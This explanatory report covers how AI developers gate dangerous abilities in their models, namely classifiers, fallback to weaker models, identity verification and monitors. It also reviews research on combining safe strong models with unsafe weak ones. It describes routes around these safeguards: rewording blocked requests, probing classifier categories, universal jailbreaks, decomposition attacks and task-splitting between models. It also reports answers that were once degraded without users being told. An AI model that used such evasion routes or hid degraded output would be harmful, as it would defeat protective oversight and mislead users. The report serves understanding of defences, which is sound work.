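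### How much the advice helps

Anthropic has published results for several combinations of models. SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro test whether a model can solve software problems, and BrowseComp tests whether it can find hard-to-locate information on the web.

| Test | Executor and advisor | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 2.7 percentage points above Sonnet alone | 11.9% less than Sonnet alone |
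| BrowseComp | Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 41.2%, compared with 19.7% for Haiku alone | 85% less than Sonnet alone |
| SWE-bench Pro | Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 | About 92% of Fable 5's score | 63% of the cost of Fable 5 alone |

The first result is an average over five trials of 300 problems in nine programming languages. Both versions used the same high effort setting, but Sonnet working alone could reason before answering, while the version with an advisor had reasoning turned off and received Anthropic's suggested instructions for programming. Some of the saving may therefore come from the missing reasoning, and some of the improvement from the instructions. Anthropic also reports that an Opus advisor improved Sonnet's scores at a lower cost on BrowseComp and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands.

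The SWE-bench Pro figures appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, which says Sonnet consulted Fable about once per task. Neither The Decoder nor Anthropic's guide to its models gives Sonnet 5's score without an advisor, so readers can't tell how much of the 92% was due to the advice. The Decoder also reports a test of the reverse arrangement, in which Fable plans the work and delegates it to several copies of Sonnet. On BrowseComp, this reached 96% of Fable's performance at 46% of the cost.

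Haiku's result on BrowseComp is the most informative about what advice can do. Its score more than doubled, rising by over 21 points, because Opus told it how to proceed. Opus could not search the web itself or write to the user. Haiku could not reason before answering, with or without the advisor, and the version with the advisor didn't get the suggested programming instructions. The test had 1,266 problems with one attempt at each, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone.

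A developer therefore can't assume that a restricted model is safe to consult just because it only gives advice. But BrowseComp measures ordinary web research, so it doesn't show how much of a dangerous skill the stronger model could convey in a few hundred words.

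## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two levels of access

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are one model under two names. Anthropic uses two names for safety reasons, whereas the advisor tool connects two different models mainly to save money. In April, Anthropic had given only a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The article also mentions a test in which Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

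Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the new model, calls Fable and Mythos "two configurations" with the same weights. Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. When no classifier fires, the two perform about equally well.

Mythos lifts different safeguards for different users, so it is not simply the unfiltered version. At launch, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for its partners in Project Glasswing. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a few researchers but keep the cyber ones. The launch announcement calls this second arrangement Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another, so the name matters less than which safeguards apply to a given customer. This is a coarse version of Wybitul's scheme, with two broad categories of knowledge and a separate approval for each.

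Because Fable and Mythos share a model, Anthropic has to train only one, but Fable also contains everything Mythos can do. A jailbreak that gets past Fable's classifiers therefore reaches the full model, including the sensitive biology that Greenblatt would have kept out of his public model. Thieves who copied the weights would not face the classifiers at all. Anthropic accepted that a determined state attacker with ample resources could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not believe such attackers were prioritizing this.

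### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose the clinic's programmer gives the whole website job to Fable 5 in Claude's app and, halfway through, asks for an exploit for the login page. The classifiers check this message along with everything else the model reads, including the clinic's files and content from connected services. They can be triggered before the model starts its answer or while it is writing.

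If a safety system blocks a request, Anthropic's system runs the request again on an Opus model in the same conversation. The programmer sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Opus has its own safety systems, which may block the request too.

A single flagged request can affect the rest of the job. The app stays on Opus until the user switches back, so Opus would also tidy the clinic's database. If the programmer does switch back, the classifiers may flag the conversation again because it still contains the request for an exploit. Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message before they retry. This is sensible for someone whose harmless question was flagged because of its wording, but an attacker would also reword a blocked request and retry. A stateless classifier would treat the reworded request as a new one.

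Users can turn automatic switching off. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model.

At launch, every fallback from Fable went to Opus 4.8. By September, fallbacks for biology and chemistry went to the newer Opus 5, while those for offensive cyber techniques still went to Opus 4.8. This is probably because Opus 5 is also too capable at hacking. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes cyber classifiers that send Opus 5's riskier requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5, which is newer still, also has biology classifiers similar to Fable's and falls back to Opus 5. As Anthropic's cheaper models improve, it has to put more of them behind a gatekeeper, and the models that can safely serve as fallbacks lag further behind the best ones.

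### What developers see and what a block costs

Companies that build software on Claude send requests to the models through Anthropic's API. When a classifier fires on a request to Fable, the API by default blocks the request instead of falling back to another model, and returns a reason that includes the classifier's category. The response has the status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the code would miss the block. Developers can write their own fallback or have Anthropic's server pass blocked requests to a model they choose. According to the system card, some of Anthropic's other interfaces always fall back, and customers cannot change this.

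A developer needs the category to find out what went wrong, but an attacker can also learn from it. Greenblatt wanted to keep attackers from seeing how his monitors reacted. Anthropic gives users more information and tries to discourage probing in other ways, including through its prices.

When a classifier blocks a request before any output, the customer still pays if the block was for biology, distillation or AI development, but not if it was for cyber. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that the areas where it charges had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model had already written. The customer also pays Opus rates for the Opus answer, although Anthropic gives a credit for the cost of having Opus process the conversation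 from the beginning.

These charges probably deter few serious attackers. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. A biologist who works with long documents might notice the charges sooner, since each 200,000-token request blocked by mistake would cost $2 at the full rate.

### Four kinds of cyber request

Anthropic trains its cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories. The table gives one example of each and shows how Anthropic intended Fable 5 to treat each category when it restored the model in July.

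| Category | What belongs in it | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Work that helps attackers far more than defenders | Software that destroys a victim's data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Professional security work that imitates an attack | Penetration testing | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Work that tends towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
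| Benign use | Work with little or no chance of abuse | Installing security patches | Allow, and treat blocks as probable mistakes |

The prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as testing whether an intruder could evade detection software. Anthropic still blocks them because attackers use them often and they can do a lot of harm. Fraud without a hacking component, cheating in games and automated web scraping are outside the scope of these classifiers, though other classifiers block some of them.

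The clinic's website job would involve three of the categories. Repairing a known flaw in the login page is benign, and writing an exploit for it is high-risk dual use. Searching the code for unknown flaws could fall into either dual-use category, because Anthropic wanted to block only "high-uplift" searches, those that find flaws other widely available models can't.

That definition of what to withhold is reasonable but hard to apply. A classifier would have to estimate what weaker models could find in code that nobody has examined yet, and the right answer changes whenever another developer releases a better model. Anthropic had relaxed the restriction on finding flaws by September, when it released Fable 5.1.

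### How the safety margin works

The boundary between these categories is uncertain, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block well into the low-risk category. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and nearly all harmful ones score above 60. The developer could send everything above 60 to the weaker model, or add a margin and send everything above 30. If an attacker disguises a harmful request so that its score drops from 75 to 50, only the lower threshold catches it. But the lower threshold also sends every harmless request between 30 and 60 to the weaker model.

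The margin also makes some successful jailbreaks less serious. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow kind of behaviour. If that behaviour is inside the margin, the attacker has gained something probably harmless that Anthropic had blocked out of caution. In June, Anthropic classified the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 as this minor kind. It also concedes that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that making a model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

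Anthropic can adjust the size of the margin, and its first adjustment made Fable more restrictive. It had withdrawn both models because of a US export-control order. Before restoring Fable on 1 July, it trained a new cyber classifier, which it says flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Why biology started with almost everything blocked

Anthropic's earlier models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, the company kept those and added a much broader one that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it did this because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would try to use the model for very risky research, and because the model had become better at practical scientific work.

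In one test, the model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a harmless type used to deliver gene therapies. The model did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

In a second test, six teams spent 16 hours using Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. Outside experts estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

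Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might replace scarce expertise. Six teams are too few to establish that specialist knowledge no longer mattered, and protecting a crop is a different task from making a weapon. Mythos 5 did not reach Anthropic's threshold for helping with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the company concluded, but it was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. That uncertainty is a good reason to use a broad classifier, at least for a while.

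Much useful biology involves dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples including live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to guard against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A knowledgeable attacker can therefore present a harmful project as research of this kind.

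### Copying Claude and building its competitors

Two of Fable's blocked areas concern other AI developers, and one of these is distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries, and that the copies might lack safeguards. The classifiers also screen for attempts to extract Fable's summarised reasoning. Flagged Fable requests fall back to Opus, while Opus 5 and 5.5 block distillation attempts outright.

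The remaining area is the development of frontier language models, the most advanced ones. The classifier covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing specialised chips or infrastructure for training a model on many computers. Anthropic worries that Claude could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems with weaker protections.

Initially, Fable handled these requests differently from all the others. It still answered them, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers worse, and the original system card stated that this was "not visible to the user". *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the methods Anthropic named included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and making small adjustments to its parameters. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

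Researchers and developers objected strongly. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in the other areas. API developers would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic also revised the system card on 11 June.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users' probing. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

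The explanation makes sense as engineering, since an attacker who never learns that a safeguard has fired has trouble working around it. But honest users weren't told either, so a researcher who got a poor answer about training infrastructure could not tell whether Fable had reached its limits or Anthropic had interfered. The low rate of 0.03% didn't help in judging any particular answer. Making the safeguard visible doesn't seem to have made it much less precise, since by September Anthropic counted this area among those with its lowest false-positive rates.

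The change settled whether users should be notified, but not whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. Willison wanted the company to drop the whole category. *Behold Mythos!* compares the rule to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build competing applications. Anthropic has both a commercial interest in slowing its competitors and a safety argument for doing so, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each influenced the decision. The safety argument for restricting cyber and biology work doesn't depend on who Anthropic's competitors are.

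### How often Fable falls back

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus as well.

The 5% is a share of sessions, so it doesn't measure how many requests fell back or how many users were affected. If every session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, a user with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one that month. But fallbacks are concentrated among certain users, so a virologist might see one in almost every session and a novelist might never see one. The figure comes from early data, before Anthropic introduced the stricter cyber classifier in July and a more permissive biology classifier in August.

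The broad classifier initially caused problems for biologists in particular. Anthropic knew it would frustrate them, but the alternative was to delay Fable for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate restricted from permitted content. It described harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on that data.

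On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in its tests. People should now get answers from Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical tasks.

Professional researchers gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% is probably mostly everyday health and education questions, which many more people ask.

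### What the fallback figures leave out

Neither the 5% nor the 85% measures how many harmful requests Fable answers. Suppose the old biology classifier flagged 1,000 requests, two of them harmful, and the new one flags 150 of the same requests. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include both harmful requests, one or neither, so it could come from a classifier that is better at recognising danger or from one that simply blocks less.

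Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. That is somewhat reassuring, but the company doesn't report how often either version misses such requests. A useful comparison would test both classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and report how many each missed. Red-team tests, in which people try to get past the safeguards, provide a different kind of evidence.

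The figures also count fallbacks, which are milder than refusals. A harmful request that Fable's classifier catches still goes to Opus, which may answer it if its own safeguards don't block it. Fallback therefore protects people only to the extent that Opus adds little to what a harmful user could already do. In the system card's cyber tests, Fable with fallback did about as well as Opus 4.8, so the classifiers removed most of the stronger model's advantage on those tasks but left the abilities that Opus 4.8 already had.

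### Thirty days of records

Under a rule introduced with Fable 5, Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even when customers use them through other companies' cloud platforms.

The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Anthropic promised these organisations that it would not train models on the stored data or use it for anything other than safety. It also promised to log every time a person looked at the data, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. People with ordinary consumer accounts noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

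The records let Anthropic investigate new jailbreaks and find false positives. A stateful monitor can also use them, though normally only those from the past 30 days. However, confidential material from hospitals, banks or law firms stays on someone else's servers, where a thief might steal it or a court might order its disclosure.

Some companies stayed away because of the rule, and Anthropic changed it with Fable 5.1 in September. The Stack reports that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts and set their own retention policies, but must still let Anthropic's systems check it for misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this can protect customers as well as zero data retention does. Anthropic also notifies some organisations that they may use Fable with zero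 retention.

### How organisations get Mythos

At first, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos 5. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing could upgrade on the first day, and the company planned to add more in consultation with the US government. It also announced a programme for a small number of biology researchers. Penn said there was no clear timeline for a more standardised way to apply.

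Anthropic now has two such programmes, the Cyber Verification Program for organisations with a legitimate defensive purpose and the Life Sciences Verification Program for those that do biological research. When Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, it had recently expanded both, and organisations could apply for Mythos through either. This is a wider route than Project Glasswing, though Anthropic's general guide to its models still ties Mythos to that project.

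The cyber programme also offers verified organisations Opus models with fewer cyber restrictions. Organisations that used Opus 4.8 through the programme could move to Opus 5, but Anthropic has not included Opus 5.5, so a verified security company that wants fewer restrictions has to use an older Opus model.

Anthropic also says it is refining the classifiers on Opus 5 and 5.5, partly by using "account trust signals", which it does not specify. This could spare established customers some false positives without a formal application. Two people who send the same request might then get answers from different models without knowing why.

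### Fable 5.2 and the pause on new releases

The November versions are still one model with two levels of access. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic cut the price by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Three weeks later, Anthropic stopped extending this arrangement to new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The essay also proposes principles for AI legislation. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety and security measures keep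 up with development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training.

In June, Anthropic described its safeguards as robust enough to release a Mythos-class model to everyone. The pause is consistent with that judgement, because it applies to new models and leaves Fable 5.2 on sale. A filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, since each failure gives an attacker access to a more capable system. The pause on general release also leaves Anthropic free to offer a new model only to vetted organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview in April.

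## How OpenAI reroutes cyber requests and verifies users

OpenAI was sending risky hacking requests to a weaker model four months before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a similar fallback. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced the release of a new model for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, and warned that some requests with an elevated cyber risk might go to the older GPT-5.2 instead. On the same day in February, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot programme in which people who prove their identity face fewer blocks on security work.

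GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A model at that level removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model passed all three tests that the company uses as warning signs, so OpenAI added the safeguards as a precaution.

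### From refusals to account restrictions

OpenAI divides sensitive security work into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. High-risk dual use includes complex exploits and large-scale scanning, while harmful actions include stealing passwords or running malware on someone else's systems. OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk requests, leave risky details out of its answers to high-risk requests, and refuse harmful actions.

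A monitor also checks the user's prompts, the model's answers and its use of tools. A fast classifier flags content related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then assigns it to a category. OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, so up to a tenth of that content may not reach the reasoning model.

If the monitor flags a request, OpenAI may reroute it. The whole request then goes to GPT-5.2, and Codex shows the user a notice (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*).

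GPT-5.2 is weaker at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex but still capable of harm. OpenAI tested its models on simulated networks, and a model passed a scenario if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeded. Of the 11 scenarios both models tried, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 passed seven. Rerouting withholds only the newer model's extra ability, as Anthropic's fallback does.

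OpenAI also tracks each account's risky activity over time, and experts review some cases. OpenAI may warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber abilities, or ban the account. According to Vaughan, repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute everything an account sends until the user gets verified or the restriction expires.

At launch, any logged-in user could use the advanced cyber abilities under this monitoring, and OpenAI required identity verification only from people who often used the high-risk ones. Someone with one unusual request can therefore avoid an identity check, but an attacker who needs only a little help may finish before OpenAI asks for verification.

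OpenAI has since retired both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, as users discuss in the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. For the stronger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI pauses a doubtful request for an extra automated check, then either continues the answer or withholds it. Users can choose to retry with the faster but less capable GPT-5.6 Luna, and this control never switches models silently. After many risky requests, the extra checks may temporarily apply to all of an account's requests to the stronger models, whatever the subject. But OpenAI still lists a switch to a fallback model among the safety messages users may see, so rerouting hasn't disappeared.

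### What applicants have to provide

Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in, and turns off sign-in by password or text-message code, so a thief can't get into the account with a stolen password. But someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. OpenAI gave people who already had access until 1 October 2026 to comply.

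Organisations apply separately, through an administrator. OpenAI may ask about their security expertise, the work they want to do and the workspace they will use. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. The programme isn't available in every region. If an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

### What approval changes

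OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) stated the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a request for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. With standard safeguards, OpenAI's system flags the chat or GPT-5.5 declines, but with Trusted Access the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on.

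The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, writes the code for it. By this standard, the clinic's programmer could probably test the login page on a private copy with ordinary approval, but would need the higher level of approval to test the live site. At launch, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a full release in June.

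Approved users still may not steal data, deploy malware, run destructive tests or work on systems without permission.

Trusted Access is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity programme. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and added two levels on 10 August. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for work such as penetration testing.

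*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
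| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the system that screens Sol's cyber requests, but that made almost no difference on this test because Sol's training still leads it to refuse. OpenAI got past those refusals by training a separate model, whereas Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one set of weights. The test is a poor measure of Blue's value because it leaves out the everyday defensive work Blue is meant for. It also measures willingness rather than skill. On another OpenAI test, which involved finding flaws and writing reports about them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol.

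Blue approval doesn't reduce refusals for the newest general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows how OpenAI treats some of its current models.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
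| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI has probably become more careful because its models have become better at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had just delayed the first Astra model after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

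Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. If the clinic's programmer applied as an individual, they would have to choose between the newest model with all its safeguards and an older one with fewer.

### Daybreak must also be switched on

An approved organisation still has to turn Daybreak on, which takes two steps. First, an administrator enables it for particular staff or projects. Then an employee using the Codex app turns on a switch before sending a request, or software using OpenAI's API names the access level in the request. If either step is missing, an approved security team gets the same refusals as anyone else.

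From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, an API request that doesn't specify a level gets standard safeguards, whereas with earlier models it got the highest level available to the organisation.

This is inconvenient, but it keeps most of an organisation's work under the normal safeguards, which limits the harm if, for example, a programming agent on a routine job follows malicious instructions hidden in a file. It offers less protection against an attacker who has taken over an approved account, because they can turn on the switch themselves.

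### Users OpenAI can't see

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. OpenAI can see that the requests come from that company's account, but may not be able to tell which of the company's customers sent them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* therefore recommends that companies label requests with a unique code for each end user.

If suspicious activity passes a threshold and the company doesn't use these codes, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to the model. If it does use them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. For organisations with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests.

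A code links one user's requests together but doesn't prove who the user is. Someone who opened a second account with the company would presumably get a new code.

This is probably also why approved organisations may not use Daybreak in products for their customers. If a vetted security firm built a public chatbot on Daybreak, anyone could use the firm's approval without going through OpenAI's checks. OpenAI bans reselling access, passing on other people's requests and building Daybreak into products for outside users, a point that Anthropic leaves open for Mythos advisors. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate programme that lets approved partners use the company's cyber models in security products and services for customers.

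### False alarms and missed attacks

Axios reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates with the leading models from several developers. Vaughan points to dozens of reports on Codex's public GitHub page about mistaken flags. In the forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer of ordinary business software complains that a warning didn't identify the prompt responsible, so they didn't know what to avoid. These complaints are good evidence that false positives happen, but they don't show how often.

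OpenAI's system card reports how the reasoning monitor performed on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline requests and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, but it gives no false-positive rate for ordinary traffic. The monitor flagged 77.8% of the prompts it should have, but only 37.1% of its flags were correct. For the model's answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three in four flagged answers were false alarms. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

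These percentages don't carry over to everyday use, where most requests are easier to judge but dangerous ones are much rarer.

The monitor also missed attacks. OpenAI gave testers six forbidden requests and asked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. In 1,375 hours, the testers found six jailbreaks that each worked on all six requests. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop one that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each. An attacker who needed that many tries would leave far more evidence for the account-level checks than one who succeeded at once.

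### The withdrawal of access in August

OpenAI's verification process has also had a technical fault, for which the company apologizes in its Daybreak troubleshooting guide. After correcting the fault, OpenAI "removed access from affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts" and invited their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. The guide doesn't give the date, the number of accounts affected or the nature of the fault.

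Users described what appears to be the same event in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One lost access on 19 August. Another lost access after being approved for more than a month, verified again at OpenAI's request and was told they were ineligible. That user says support staff confirmed the fault but couldn't restore the earlier approval.

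It is unclear which of the two decisions about that user was wrong. If the affected users didn't qualify, the fault let them in, and some of them had reduced safeguards for weeks. If they did qualify, OpenAI shut out legitimate defenders. A mistake about whether someone qualifies affects all of that person's security work, while a classifier's mistake may affect only one request.

### Checking the person and checking the request

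OpenAI can run a classifier on everyone's requests without knowing who sent them, but the classifier can't establish whether the clinic hired the programmer. Even after an identity check shows who the programmer is, OpenAI still relies largely on their promise to test only systems they have permission to test.

OpenAI expects some bad actors to get through. The system card mentions failures by the company that verifies identities, and banned users who return under new names. OpenAI therefore continues to monitor approved users and can remove those who often ask for harmful actions.

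A decomposition attack could avoid both kinds of check. If each step of a hacking campaign counts as low-risk dual use, the public model is supposed to help with all of them, and the attacker never has to verify their identity. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks and calls it "under-studied".

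## Experiments that combine a safe strong model with an unsafe weak one

A strong model that refuses every harmful request can still help someone do harm. Many harmful projects combine hard tasks that look innocent with easy tasks that are openly malicious. The strong model will do the hard tasks, and a weaker model without safeguards can do the easy ones.

Unsafe weak models are easy to get. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no gatekeeper sees the requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are much easier to remove from these models than from models that developers keep on their own servers.

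### How Jones and colleagues defined the problem

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) formally defines this kind of misuse and tests it. An adversary has several models available and wants an output that meets some malicious condition, such as a working hacking script. At each turn, the adversary uses everything produced so far to choose a model and write a prompt for it. The adversary wins if an output meets the condition within a fixed number of turns. With only one model available, this is ordinary misuse. Combining models helps when they have different strengths, for example when one is more capable and another refuses less.

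A model counts as safe for a task if it can't accomplish the task by itself, which is what developers usually test. In the final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Jones and colleagues reject an alternative definition, under which a safe model always refuses to produce harmful output. They reject it because a spell-checker wouldn't meet it, and because a powerful new model could meet it and still greatly increase what weak models can do.

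The experiments also have to limit the adversary's own abilities. Someone who can already write the hacking script could have a model copy it, and the model would have contributed nothing. The researchers therefore mostly studied automated misuse, in which a person fixes one strategy in advance and a program applies it to every task.

For some tasks, a person decided how to divide the work between the models. Other tasks had no obvious division, so the weak model chose related harmless problems for the strong model to solve, then used the solutions when it attempted the original task. Automated splitting is more worrying for a defender because it requires less expertise and is easy to repeat on a large scale.

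### What each model achieved alone and together

The researchers compared each combination with two baselines. In one, a single model attempted the whole task at once. In the other, a single model did all the parts, which tests whether splitting the task is enough to explain the improvement.

The strong models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3, so the scores are out of date. The table gives success rates for some of the combinations and, for the strong model alone, the better available baseline.

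| Task | Weak and strong model | Weak model, whole task | Weak model, all parts | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Same | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Same | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
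| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |

The first row is the paper's best-known result and the largest gain of any pair in the code experiment. Mixtral gained only six points on the same task, which could be chance with 300 examples. Llama 2 13B, which isn't in the table, never got above 4% with any Claude model's help. The weak model evidently has to be good enough to complete the task with the strong model's help.

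On the hacking scripts, the strong models (Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus) refused at least 96% of the time, while the weak Mistral and Mixtral models answered 99% of the time but usually got the script wrong. Splitting the task into parts and giving them all to one model rarely helped much, so most of the improvement from combining models must come from the second model.

GPT-4 judged the code and scripts, which is a weakness, and some of the researchers struggled to judge correctness without a language model's help. The researchers labeled the images by hand, without knowing which model had made each one. Another experiment, on manipulative social media posts, is less convincing because GPT-4 played the people whose opinions the posts were supposed to change.

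The researchers also didn't try very hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a good jailbreak might have beaten the combinations on some tasks. They answer that combining models would still work against a strong model that nobody could jailbreak. That seems right, because the strong model does only what its developer allows.

### Questions that isolate the strong model's contribution

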